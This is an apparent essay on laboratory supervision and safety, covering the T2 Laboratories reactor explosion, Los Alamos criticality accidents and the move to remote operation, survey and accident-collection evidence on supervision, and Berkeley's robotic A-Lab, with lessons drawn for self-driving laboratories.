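| Before heating | Nothing unusual | Testing the cooling |
| About 182 °C, cooling started | Temperature still rising | Opening the water supply and bypass valves fully, if the fault was in the supply valve |
| 1:23 pm, call to the owners | A cooling problem | Backup water, if already connected; leaving the site |
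| Owners back on site | Several alarms | Leaving the site |
| Emergency vent opens | Gas escaping with a roar | Almost nothing |

The operator could see that the temperature was rising but not why. A valve might have stuck, scale might have blocked a pipe, or the temperature reading might have been wrong. Investigators could not identify the failed part afterwards either. An earlier version of the procedures told operators to open the supply and bypass valves fully if they lost cooling, but the version in use had no emergency instructions for a loss of cooling. It is unclear whether he tried opening the valves fully.

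He also had no simple way to stop the reaction. T2 loaded all the sodium at the start, so there was no feed to shut off. The Health and Safety Executive recommends adding one ingredient gradually where possible, which leaves less unreacted material in the vessel if something fails.

The workers at T2 probably could not have saved the reactor in ten minutes, but they had time to leave. People can walk about 800 metres in that time, and the blast broke windows up to about 520 metres away. Some debris flew farther, so they would not have been completely safe. But nobody at T2 expected more than a fire, and they called the chemical engineer back because they thought he could bring the reaction under control. A written rule to evacuate at a set temperature might have saved all four lives, but T2 could not have written one without knowing about the second reaction.

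### Three safeguards that came down to one

T2 appeared to have three safeguards: the cooling system, an operator who could respond if it failed, and an emergency vent.

The cooling depended on one water supply and could fail if a valve, the air system that moved the valves or the supply pipe failed. T2 ran the cooling system's parts until they broke instead of maintaining them. The site had a second source of water, but someone would have had to attach hoses by hand, and Hall said there was no time for that. He said a proper backup would have needed its own line, automatic valve and pump. Such backups are wired separately from the main controls and switch on by themselves. John Bresland, the CSB's chairman, described them as common practice for particularly dangerous hazards.

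The vent was a four-inch pipe closed by a rupture disk, a metal plate made to burst at a set pressure. T2 had sized the vent for the hydrogen that the reaction normally produced. *Safety Module 1* (Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, 2021) explains that when the disk burst, at 400 psig, the reaction was already producing gas far faster than the pipe could release it. In the CSB's tests, the pressure rose by more than 500 pounds per square inch per second. At that rate, it would take about nine seconds to rise from 400 to 5,000, the pressure at which the reactor burst. This agrees with the investigators' estimate of less than ten seconds.

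The CSB concluded that no vent set to open at 400 psig, whatever its size, was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. The existing four-inch vent probably would have worked if set to open at 75 psig, because the liquid would have boiled off early and carried heat and ingredients out with it. Hall understood, from secondhand accounts, that T2 had chosen the setting to suit all three production steps, which took place in the same vessel. A lower setting might therefore have required changes to the later steps.

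Both the operator and the vent were too slow for this fault, so safety depended on the cooling alone.

### When a person has enough time

Supervision can prevent harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*,

where *T* is the time from the first detectable sign of a fault until nobody can stop the process. Nuclear regulators use much the same test. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* expects automatic systems to deal with fast faults on their own at first. Where operators must act later, the plant has to show that they have time to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. Guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, on manual actions during fires also calls for timed demonstrations, which are more reliable than asking people how long they think they would need.

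At T2, *T* ended before the explosion. If the operator called just as the mixture passed 182 °C, and the simple doubling rule gives it ten minutes, the mixture would have reached 199 °C, where the second reaction starts, after about seven minutes. The real limit was probably shorter, because he had tried the cooling before he asked for help. The owners' journey, the visit to the reactor and the search for the mechanic would all have had to fit into those seven minutes, with time left to attach the hoses.

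The operator escalated the problem when he called the owners, which the students at Texas Tech had failed to do. But the call used up time he did not have. He needed authority to act, a written instruction and a backup that he could start from the control room. Even with these, an automatic system would have been more reliable.

More time does not help if the planned response does not work. At the Japanese plant, the tank's contents boiled about an hour after the alarm. But the tank had too few thermometers, so the reaction was well under way before anyone noticed, and spraying water on the tank could not stop it.

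There is a reasonable case for leaving some alarms to people. The Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) points out that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and that automatic systems fail too. This argument is strongest when a shutdown is costly and the fault develops slowly. At T2, releasing cooling water unnecessarily might have spoiled a batch, but that loss would have been small compared with an explosion.

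Even a well-designed human response has limited value. The Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic alarm and the operator's response to it with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. If the cooling failed once a year and nothing else could prevent an explosion, a tenfold reduction would still leave about one explosion every ten years. The reduction at T2 was probably much smaller, because the operator had no instructions for this fault and no backup ready to use.

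### The matching step in a closed loop

This failure could occur in a closed loop while an experiment is running, when a sensor detects a fault and the system either acts or waits for a person. The system can wait if the experiment will stay safe for longer than the slowest realistic response, which at night includes waking someone and bringing them in. It can usually wait after a jammed sample holder or an odd measurement, but often not after a toxic gas leak or a loss of cooling in a reaction that heats itself, so the last two faults need an interlock. Stopping the robot is not enough, because the reaction continues after the arm stops moving, and switching off the stirrer can make hot spots worse. The interlock might close the feed of an ingredient, start separate cooling or open a vent to a safe place. It should have its own sensor, because a wrong temperature reading could mislead both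 the software and the supervisor. The designers should also test the interlock by triggering it under safe conditions.

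## Los Alamos, from 1945: critical experiments moved to remote control

The explosion at T2 Laboratories killed both people in the control room, which was 50 feet from the reactor. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, began running its most dangerous experiments from a quarter of a mile away in 1947, after two scientists died doing them by hand. Accidents continued after the move, but none gave anyone a significant dose of radiation.

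These critical experiments bring nuclear material close to the point where a chain reaction sustains itself, in order to measure it. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each splitting, or fission, causes *k* more on average, the reaction dies out while *k* is below 1 and sustains itself at 1, when the material is critical. Above 1 the reaction grows, sometimes far too fast for anyone to respond. Experimenters raise *k* in steps, for instance by adding a reflector, a material that sends escaping neutrons back. Below the critical point, the material multiplies the neutrons from a small source by

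*M* = 1/(1 − *k*),

so 1/*M* falls towards zero as *k* approaches 1. If they plot 1/*M* after every step, they can predict which step would make the material critical before they take it.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments around the world. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) still refers readers to that edition and dates the last reported criticality accident of any kind to 1999.

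### Two deaths in nine months

On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would take the assembly past the critical point. He drew his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the stack. He quickly pushed it off, but he had received about 510 rem, a unit of radiation dose of which a few hundred can be fatal, and he died 28 days later. The only other person exposed, an Army guard who had no part in the experiment, received about 50 rem. Daghlian had the right information and made the right decision, but because he was holding the brick over the plutonium by hand, a slip was enough to cause the accident.

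According to *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996), the laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone. On May 21, 1946, seven other people were in the room with Louis Slotin, who led the critical assembly group. One was a colleague named Graves, who was due to run experiments while Slotin was away and had asked him for a demonstration. Five others had different duties, and the seventh was a security guard.

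Malenfant reprints a report that Raemer Schreiber, one of the seven others in the room, wrote a week later. Slotin offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if Slotin did it that fast but stay if he took half an hour, then went back to his own work. Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the same plutonium sphere that had killed Daghlian, with one edge of the shell resting on a screwdriver, and the shell slipped. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin flipped the shell off. The reaction released only about as much energy as it takes to boil a mug of water, but the radiation killed Slotin nine days later. The others received between 37 and 360 rem.

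The physicist Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on, according to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016). Schreiber thought that Slotin had "nominally complied with" the rules. The counters were running, observers were present, and Slotin had provided wedges to stop the shell from falling. Schreiber also said that most of the people in the room knew enough to object, but nobody did. The rules banned working alone but did not give the second person anything to do. Schreiber proposed that every new assembly have an observer whose job was to stop anything that looked hazardous. He also wanted people moved to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

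Malenfant, writing fifty years later in the style of a modern incident report, blamed management for not requiring controls after earlier accidents. Schreiber may have wanted to defend a dying colleague, and by his own argument he shared the responsibility. But he also wrote that Slotin had assembled the parts too quickly and without enough thought about the method, so he and Malenfant disagreed less than their conclusions suggest.

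The laboratory also had two accidents earlier in 1945. In February, a machine built to produce short bursts of fission produced one large enough to damage its uranium. In June, water probably leaked into a box of uranium during an experiment, and three people received significant doses. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, report that nobody considered either event a criticality accident at the time. They stress the intense wartime pressure and how little anyone could calculate in advance. Those conditions help to explain the early methods, but the war had been over for months when Slotin gave his demonstration.

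### A quarter of a mile away

Los Alamos stopped all assembly by hand after Slotin's accident and began remote work in April 1947. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) describes how the laboratory chose to protect people with distance instead of heavy walls. It also chose simple machines that made a few movements over complex robots with something like human dexterity. Where possible, these machines relied on gravity to pull the material apart if something failed.

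People still stacked the material by hand, in two or more portions that were each small enough to be safe, and then left. A machine brought the portions together while the crew watched from the control room. If the radiation passed a set level, the machine automatically separated them (a "scram").

Schreiber had seen that distance alone would not be enough, because if Slotin had used remote control, nobody would have been there to flip the shell off, and the reaction might have become a real explosion. He wrote that Slotin himself was the "safety device." The new rules therefore required two independent devices on each assembly, either of which could stop the chain reaction. They also required written procedures and a prediction of the critical point from earlier measurements, and they allowed any crew member to stop an experiment.

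The laboratory also had to make sure that the building was empty. *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* (Geer, Koontz and colleagues, 1969) describes a fenced area around each building and a key that operators needed both to power the machines and to open the gate. The key was locked in place while a machine had power, so nobody could use it to open the gate. This interlock was more reliable than asking people to stay out.

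### Accidents before and after the move

Twelve of the 38 accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe in reactors and critical experiments happened at Los Alamos. People were at or near the equipment in four of them and operated it remotely in seven. The remaining accident, in February 1945, falls in between because the crew triggered the machine with a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks, and the table leaves it out.

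| Date | Operated | What went wrong | Fissions (10¹⁵) | Significant exposures | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | In the room | Water probably leaked into the uranium | 30–40 | 3 | Minor |
| August 1945 | By hand | A brick slipped | 10 | 2, one fatal | None |
| May 1946 | By hand | A shell slipped | 3 | 8, one fatal | None |
| December 1949 | By hand | An operator pulled out two control rods together | 30–40 | None | None |
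| February 1951 | Remotely | The scram moved two pieces closer together | 100 | None | Minor |
| April 1952 | Remotely | Two people miscalculated | 15 | None | None |
| February 1954 | Remotely | An operator probably set a control rod wrongly | 56 | None | Minor |
| July 1956 | Remotely | The machine closed too fast | 32 | None | None |
| February 1957 | Remotely | Nearby material reflected more neutrons than expected | 120 | None | Severe |
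| June 1960 | Remotely | The assembly became critical before it had fully closed | 60 | None | Minor |
| December 1962 | Remotely | The crew relied on a check that nobody had made | 30 | None | None |

Each of the remote accidents involved at least five times as many fissions as the one that killed Slotin, and the largest, in 1957, involved 40 times as many, but people were much farther away. Radiation from a small source weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a person 400 metres away receives about 1/160,000 of the dose at one metre, and even less because air absorbs some of the radiation. If a similar share of the radiation escaped in both accidents, the 1957 burst would have given someone 400 metres away about 1/4,000 of the dose one metre from Slotin's accident.

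This is good evidence that distance protected people once an accident had happened. New rules and better machines may have prevented some accidents, but they could not have reduced how much of a given burst's radiation reached the control room. The worldwide record also supports this. Eight of the 38 accidents were fatal, and all twelve people killed were close to the assembly or reactor.

It is much harder to say whether remote experiments went wrong less often. Three accidents happened with people beside the equipment in the twelve months to May 1946, and seven happened under remote control in the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962 (Paxton counts eight, over a longer period). Nobody seems to have counted the experiments done by hand, and there are only rough figures for the remote ones. *Hazards Evaluation for the Los Alamos Critical Assembly Facility* (Geer, Koontz and colleagues, 1962) puts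 the number of critical assemblies at "many hundreds". One machine, Lady Godiva, produced about 1,000 planned bursts and had two accidents, or about one for every 500 bursts. The laboratory also changed its equipment, its rules and the kind of experiments it did, so even a complete count could not isolate the effect of distance on the accident rate.

### Three accidents with nobody in the room

In February 1951, a crew was measuring how close two pieces of uranium could come in a tank of water before they became critical. The measurement went well, and the crew finished by triggering the scram, the fastest of several ways the designers had provided to stop the reaction. Paxton describes this as "a flourish". The scram lifted one piece out so quickly that its movement through the water swung it towards the other piece, and the reaction ran away. The crew saw a cloud of vapour on the television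 screen, and their neutron counters jammed. The uranium had slight surface damage, and people were using the area again two days later.

The April 1952 accident began when two people independently miscalculated whether the next stack of uranium plates would be safe. The crew was building a cylinder from the plates and had already measured smaller stacks. The rules required them to plot 1/*M* against the number of plates, which would have clearly shown that the next stack was unsafe, but nobody drew the graph. The scram separated the plates after the burst, and no one was hurt and the uranium was undamaged. Having a second person repeat the calculation was a weaker check than the graph, which would have used measurements of the actual plates.

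The third case comes from another laboratory, Lawrence Livermore in California, where people were protected by shielding rather than distance. In March 1963, a machine there raised a uranium cylinder into a set of uranium rings in steps. Seven steps went as planned and the eighth looked normal. Then the chain reaction suddenly went out of control. Investigators believed that the cylinder was slightly off centre and had lifted one or more rings, which then dropped into place. The earlier measurements had been of a slightly different arrangement than the crew thought. About 15 kg of uranium burned and 10 kg melted across the floor. Nobody received more than 0.12 rem, but the room was highly contaminated.

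### Mistakes continued

Planning mistakes continued after the move to remote control. In 1952 the calculation was wrong, and in 1962 the crew wrongly assumed that somebody had run and checked the assembly the day before. Planning mistakes probably also contributed in 1956, when the crew approached the critical point too fast after changing the assembly, and in 1957, when people may have underestimated the effect of material they had moved close to the machine.

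It is unclear whether distance made people less careful. The laboratory deliberately accepted more risk to equipment. Geer and colleagues wrote in 1962 that remote operation meant "a higher degree of property risk". They thought people were most at risk when the building was open, particularly while stacking material by hand. McLaughlin and colleagues list no accidents in Los Alamos experiments after 1962, perhaps because the laboratory learned from its mistakes or tried fewer new arrangements. In a foreword to McLaughlin and colleagues' review, Paxton recalls that the person at the controls in the first remote accident exclaimed "a disaster!" He notes that none of the remote accidents harmed the operators, but thought that people should still have avoided the errors behind them.

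An error no worse than the 1952 miscalculation at Los Alamos, when the crew was a quarter of a mile away, could still kill someone working beside the assembly. In June 1997, an experimenter at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, was rebuilding an assembly that colleagues had used safely in 1972. He miscopied one dimension from the old logbook, and was working alone and without the required paperwork. The machine had a control room behind about three metres of concrete, but people loaded it by hand. He dropped a copper shell onto the uranium, which started a runaway chain reaction, and he died within three days. The automatic scram worked but could not stop the reaction, which continued for almost a week.

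### The matching step in a closed loop

In a self-driving laboratory, a badly chosen experiment could cause the same kind of accident, either while the machines run it or when people come in to reload, clean or repair them. Distance protects the operator during the run but not the equipment, and the 1957 accident put Lady Godiva permanently out of service. Neighbours are protected only if they are also far away. The nearest homes to the Los Alamos site were about two miles off, whereas a self-driving laboratory may share a building and its ventilation with people who know nothing about the run. Maintenance staff lose the protection as soon as they walk in. At Sarov in 1963, two people received about 370 and 550 rem while adjusting a remotely operated machine that still contained nuclear material and had its automatic shutdown detectors off. Distance also doesn't protect people who are sent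 a dangerous product, such as the customers who received live anthrax from Dugway. A self-driving laboratory could copy the Los Alamos key, so that the robots have no power while the door is open. But cutting the power does not make a reactive mixture safe, so the interlock should also keep the door shut until a sensor or a person outside has confirmed that the reaction is over.

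## What surveys and accident collections show about supervision

The six cases so far were exceptional, so they cannot show how often supervision fails in ordinary laboratories. Surveys of laboratory staff and larger collections of accidents suggest that weak supervision is common, but they are poor evidence of how many accidents it causes.

### Accident collections

The largest count of supervision failures comes from *Current challenges of university laboratory* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which traced the causes of 64 fires and explosions in university laboratories. The researchers counted 98 failures by managers to supervise, 105 violations of experimental procedures, 106 gaps in procedures and 92 gaps in training programmes.

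All four totals are larger than 64, the number of accidents, so one accident could add several failures to a total. The 98 supervision failures average about 1.5 per accident, but a few badly run laboratories may account for many of them. The share of accidents that involved weak supervision could therefore be much lower than the total suggests. The researchers also selected accidents they considered typical, and these may not represent the rest.

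Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *The Proportion and the Impact of Human Factor*, reviewed 90 accidents from 1991 to 2021 in chemical, mechanical, biological and other laboratories. Human factors were the most common type of both direct and indirect cause. The category is too broad to show much about supervision, since it can cover both a student who picks the wrong syringe and a PI who never checks.

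Injury records include many more minor accidents. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (Simmons, Matos and Simpson, 2016) used 8,071 injury reports filed by Iowa State University employees between 2001 and 2014, of which 1,497 came from laboratories. From 2007 on, animals caused 26% of the laboratory injuries, cuts made up 23% and chemicals caused 9%. Student employees and graduate assistants suffered 41% of them. The researchers did not examine fault, because earlier research had found that investigators tend to assume the worker did something unsafe. Their data therefore describe ordinary injuries well but don't show how often supervision was a factor.

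The U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014) discusses supervision, along with planning and hazard analysis, using accidents at universities, schools and the department's own laboratories. But it takes its accounts of the Texas Tech and UCLA accidents from the original investigations, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

Canada has a more useful figure, because laboratories there must report exposures to dangerous pathogens and toxins and investigate the causes. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 confirmed exposures. The laboratories cited "management and oversight" in 20 of them, or 28%, and human factors in 62%. The management category also covers poor risk assessment and a lack of audits, so supervision alone may account for less than 28%. But the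 laboratories were investigating themselves and may have been reluctant to blame their managers.

South Korea also requires accident reports, and its count of laboratories makes it possible to estimate an accident rate. Its laboratories reported 1,711 accidents between 2019 and August 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Laboratory Safety Accidents*. The same newspaper's *Last Year, Laboratory Accidents Increased* gives a total of 81,346 laboratories. The rate is therefore about 3.7 reported accidents per 1,000 laboratories a year. It leaves out minor injuries because the law requires reports only for injuries that need more than three days of treatment, according to *Analysis of accidents in chemistry/chemical engineering laboratories in Korea* (Kim, Jo and Roh, 2024). The rate also cannot show whether poorly supervised laboratories had more accidents. Only nine accidents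 were serious enough to require a government investigation.

### Feeling safe and getting hurt

In 2012 the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety surveyed about 2,400 scientists, with help from Nature's publisher and the safety-software company BioRAFT. According to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, 86% thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, but just under half had been injured. The most common injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks, so someone who has been injured may still reasonably call the laboratory safe. However, 30% had witnessed at least one injury that needed medical attention.

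The answers about reporting are more worrying. Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?*, written by BioRAFT's president, reports that 26% of junior researchers had been injured without telling their supervisor. Nearly half (48%) had seen a colleague break a safety rule and had not reported it, as happened with Brown's large batches at Texas Tech, while 23% had seen a violation and reported it. A PI who hears of few problems may therefore underestimate how many there are. Of the respondents who had a supervisor, 40% said that person did not regularly check whether they were working safely.

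The organisers e-mailed people registered on Nature's website and asked research leaders to pass the survey on to their staff. People with strong views on safety may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

### What PIs and junior researchers report

Senior and junior scientists gave different answers about the same subjects. The University of Maryland's *Research Safety Survey* (2021), which began in 2014, found similar differences between 81 PIs and 143 other researchers. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed.

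| Statement | Survey | PIs or senior staff | Junior or other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate safety measures are in place | 2012 | 94 | 69 |
| People work alone in the laboratory every day | 2012 | 26 | 40 |
| The PI has set clear rules for working alone | Maryland | 81 | 50 |
| The PI gives feedback on safety | Maryland | 75 | 45 |
| The PI enforces the safety rules | Maryland | 91 | 69 |
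| New hazardous materials or procedures need prior approval | Maryland | 92 | 68 |

The last row matters most for preventing accidents. Nearly all the PIs thought their laboratories required approval for new hazards, but about a third of the researchers did not report such a rule. A researcher who does not know about the rule will not ask for approval. The students at Texas Tech likewise did not know that their PIs had set a strict limit.

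Some of the gap may come from who answered. Only 15–20% of Maryland's PIs and 4–7% of its researchers took part, and the two groups did not necessarily work in the same laboratories. PIs who volunteer for a safety survey probably care more about safety than most. But the researchers nearly matched the PIs on whether people learn to use equipment safely before they are allowed to use it (86% against 90%), and on wearing protective equipment (89% against 92%). The gap was widest on feedback and rules for working alone, which depend on what the PI tells people. Half of the PIs spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, so they may have overestimated how much of this reached their staff.

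A private American university had no list of its PIs and laboratory supervisors when Faulconer, Dixon and colleagues (2020) wanted to survey them for *Surveying the Safety Culture of Academic Laboratories*. The researchers contacted 42 department heads and administrators, who identified 52 people. Eight answered the survey.

### Four kinds of unsafe supervision

"Poor supervision" can mean several different things. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation accidents, turns the Swiss cheese model into a checklist. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and the influence of the wider organisation. It then divides unsafe supervision into four kinds:

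- *Inadequate supervision*: the supervisor does not provide enough training, guidance or checking.
- *Badly planned work*: the supervisor assigns or approves work whose plan exposes people to too much risk.
- *Failure to correct a known problem*: the supervisor knows about a hazard or a bad practice and lets it continue.
- *A supervisor's own violation*: the supervisor knowingly breaks a rule.

The earlier cases fit roughly as follows. A dash means that there is no clear example.

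| Case | Inadequate supervision | Badly planned work | Known problem not corrected | Supervisor's own violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Nobody checked how Sangji transferred the reagent | Larger batch, transfer not discussed | Missing lab coats | Alleged, never tried |
| Texas Tech | PIs did not check quantities | – | The 30 gram near miss | – |
| Hawaii | – | Explosive gases in a tank made for air | Flash in the small vessel | – |
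| CDC and Dugway | Nobody reviewed CDC's method | CDC used dangerous strains needlessly | Dugway ignored a positive test | Unclear |
| T2 | – | No automatic backup cooling | Early batches that overheated | – |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | Nobody had the job of stopping Slotin | Assembly by hand | Assembly by hand continued after Daghlian's death | Unclear |

Several of these placements are debatable, and analysts using the same report can reach different results. Morshidi, Petihie and Norazahar (2018) relied mainly on the CSB's report in *Analyzing Human Factors Contributing to the Explosion in Texas Tech University Laboratory*. They found an example of inadequate supervision but wrote "no information available" for the other three kinds, although the CSB's report describes the 30 gram near miss, which fits the third kind fairly well.

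All six cases have an entry in the column for known problems. Of the four categories, this one is the most useful for judging a supervisor, because investigators can often establish what the supervisor knew before the accident. Inadequate supervision is much easier to allege afterwards, since any accident can be taken as proof of it.

### The same supervision on uneventful days

The main objection to blaming accidents on poor supervision is that the same supervision is usually not followed by an accident. A PI who meets students once a week and trusts them the rest of the time may do so for decades without one. Faults are also common, as Texas Tech's inspectors found. At one Chinese university, inspectors recorded 1,919 safety faults in a system covering 1,290 laboratories, according to Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Management of Laboratory Safety Causes in Universities*.

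A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *a* be the share of accidents that happen in weakly supervised laboratories, and *b* the share of all laboratories that are weakly supervised. An accident is then

*R* = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*b*(1 − *a*)]

times as likely in a weakly supervised laboratory as in a well supervised one. Suppose investigators find weak supervision in 80% of accidents. If 40% of all laboratories are weakly supervised, *R* is 6, and supervision looks very important. If 80% of all laboratories are weakly supervised, *R* is 1, and supervision makes no difference. A collection of accidents can provide only *a*.

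Hindsight can also inflate *a*. The 40% in this example is the share of respondents in the 2012 survey who said their supervisor did not regularly check on them. An investigator who knows about an explosion may call a weekly meeting inadequate, even though a survey respondent would have counted it as regular checking. If supervision met the survey's standard in half of the accidents blamed on weak supervision, *a* falls to 40% and *R* falls from 6 to 1.

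Hindsight can also lead people to blame students or lab workers rather than supervisors. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) describes a study of 574 accidents at Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984, in which chemistry educators mostly blamed careless students. It also notes that many accounts of Sangji's case focused on her failure to use the safety shower, but the two postdoctoral researchers who helped her did not think of it either.

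The best reply to the objection would come from studies that compare supervision in laboratories with and without accidents. Imke Schroeder of the Center for Laboratory Safety and her colleagues made such a comparison using the American answers to the 2012 survey. The share of junior academic researchers who had seen or suffered three or more major injuries was 72% where the PI did not actively support safety and 36% where the PI checked on it, according to UCLA's *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015).

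These percentages are hard to reconcile with the full survey, in which only 30% of respondents had witnessed a major injury. The university may have described the figures wrongly, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. Schroeder's *Improving the Culture of Research Safety* also shows a difference between the two groups, in a chart based on 406 students and postdoctoral researchers. But the same people reported both the injuries and the PI's behaviour, and seeing a bad accident may lead someone to judge the PI more harshly. Schroeder said that the relationship was "not necessarily causal".

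*Characteristic Analysis of Laboratory Accidents in Korea* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) depends less on individual opinions. It compared South Korean institutions that had accidents between 2018 and 2020 with those that did not. At the institutions with accidents, fewer laboratory directors and researchers had completed their safety training. Accident rates were also higher at institutions that had failed to carry out routine and regular inspections. However, the institutions with accidents had more researchers and laboratories and spent more on safety. The spending is unlikely to have caused the accidents, since larger institutions have both more opportunities for an accident and bigger safety budgets. They may also find it harder to train everyone.

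A survey of 220 people at Lebanon's public university gives another reason for caution (Nasrallah, El Kak and colleagues, 2022, *Prevalence of Accident Occurrence Among Scientific Laboratory Workers*). Of those trained to manage hazardous products, 31% had had an accident, compared with 49% of the others. The difference was larger for training on eyewash stations: 15% of those with the training had had an accident, compared with 52% of those without it. People use an eyewash after an accident, so this training is unlikely to have prevented many. Those who received it may instead have worked in better run laboratories or done less hazardous work.

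These comparisons are some evidence that a supervisor's attention reduces accidents, but they cannot show by how much. A stronger study would rate supervision first and count injuries afterwards.

### Universities and industry

According to a popular statistic, researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in a university laboratory than in an industrial one. The figure comes from a 2013 letter by three chemical company executives to the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. The magazine later called it inaccurate in an editor's note, which Chemjobber (2016) reproduced in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates*. The executives had compared the injury rate for entire academic institutions with the rate for all of Dow Chemical. The academic rate included groundskeepers and dining halls and may have left out students, while Dow's rate included factories.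 Dow also doesn't represent all of industry, which includes small companies like T2.

Nasrallah and colleagues repeated the claim in 2022, after the correction, and attributed it to the federal workplace safety agency. An older claim is that the difference is 10 to 100 times. Jim Kaufman, a safety specialist, told Owens (2016) that this range was his own estimate and did not come from a single data set.

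Countries with mandatory reporting have actual accident counts, but comparisons between sectors depend on how the rates are calculated. In South Korea, universities reported 1,003 of the 1,711 accidents and company laboratories reported 393. There are 338 universities and 3,521 company research institutes, so universities had about 27 times as many accidents per institution. But a university probably has many more laboratories than a typical company institute, and Hyundai's research centre alone reported 200 of the 393 company accidents. In Canada, academic laboratories averaged 107 exposures per 1,000 licences a year between 2016 and 2023, about nine times the 11.5 in private industry. Government public health laboratories had a higher rate than either, at 165. The number of people working under each licence may differ between sectors, however.

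There is better evidence that university researchers take fewer precautions. In Schroeder's analysis, as Ménard and Trant report it, 18% of academic researchers said they assessed risks, compared with 43% in industry, and 66% said they regularly wore a lab coat, compared with 87% in industry. Only 120 of the respondents worked in industry, and all of these figures are self-reported. University laboratories may well be more dangerous on average, but none of the multipliers is reliable.

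### Interventions with measured effects

Few studies have tested whether a change in supervision or training reduces accidents. Ménard and Trant found that studies of safety programmes rarely had control groups, often introduced several changes at once and generally did not measure accidents. One study of specific training sessions found that people reported better knowledge and attitudes but did not behave more safely. In another, students recorded their classmates' unsafe behaviour, and every kind became less common except mobile phone use. People may behave better while someone is recording them, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last.

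Legal requirements can change what researchers do before an experiment. British law requires risk assessments, and in the 2012 survey almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved form for them, compared with a quarter of Americans. More than half of the Americans assessed risks "informally". A form gives someone else a chance to notice a problem, although it does not guarantee careful thought.

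The strongest study of a reform, *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023), examines the University of California, which increased inspections and training and tightened its rules for dangerous chemicals after Sangji's death. The study followed 592 chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017 and compared those that did experiments with those that did only theory or computing, which the new rules did not affect. This comparison helps separate the effect of the reforms from changes that affected all chemists.

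The experimental laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence against the common complaint that safety rules seriously slow research. At UCLA, the few laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily also cut their use of flammable compounds and of hazardous compounds that were new to them. This is encouraging because avoiding a hazard ranks at the top of the hierarchy of controls. But the study did not measure injuries, and it cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of Harran's prosecution, which gave every PI a personal reason to be careful.

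South Korea may provide a better test. In April 2026 its government approved fines for laboratory heads whose failure to analyse risks or enforce the use of protective equipment leads to a serious accident, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Expands Safety Management Personnel and Strengthens Accountability*. It will also require dedicated safety managers in high-risk laboratories and raise the minimum training for students there from two hours to four. The government plans to introduce the measures in phases. If they reach some laboratories before others, researchers could use the mandatory accident reports to compare the two groups. But they would have to allow for changes in reporting, because the threat of a fine gives laboratory heads a reason to hide accidents.

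## Berkeley's A-Lab: alerts at night and review after publication

Surveys and accident records mostly describe laboratories where people handle the materials. In the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots make and measure inorganic powders around the clock. Its staff have published how often the machines fail, and outside chemists have re-examined its best-known results. Together, these sources show fairly clearly which problems reach a supervisor.

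### From powder to the next attempt

Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, describe how the laboratory handles a sample:

1. A dispenser weighs the starting powders into a vial with ten small ceramic balls.
2. A machine adds ethanol, mixes the contents for ten minutes and transfers the slurry to a crucible, where it dries.
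3. A robot arm loads the crucible into a furnace.
4. After the sample cools, a shaker breaks it up into powder, and the robots press some of it into a disc.
5. An instrument directs X-rays at the disc for eight minutes. The angles at which they come out strongly depend on how the atoms are arranged.
6. Software compares this pattern with known crystal structures and estimates which compounds are present, and how much of each.

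Either software or people can choose the next experiment. In the 2023 campaign that made the laboratory famous, software took recipes from the scientific literature. When a recipe failed, the software used earlier results and thermodynamics to choose different starting powders, according to *AI for Science in Space* (2026). An AI agent now interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, according to Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026). But Walters and colleagues used a fixed list of 1,035 reactions, covering every pair of 46 common powders, and set the temperatures with a rule of thumb. Robots ran the reactions, but there was no closed loop in which the results determined the next experiment.

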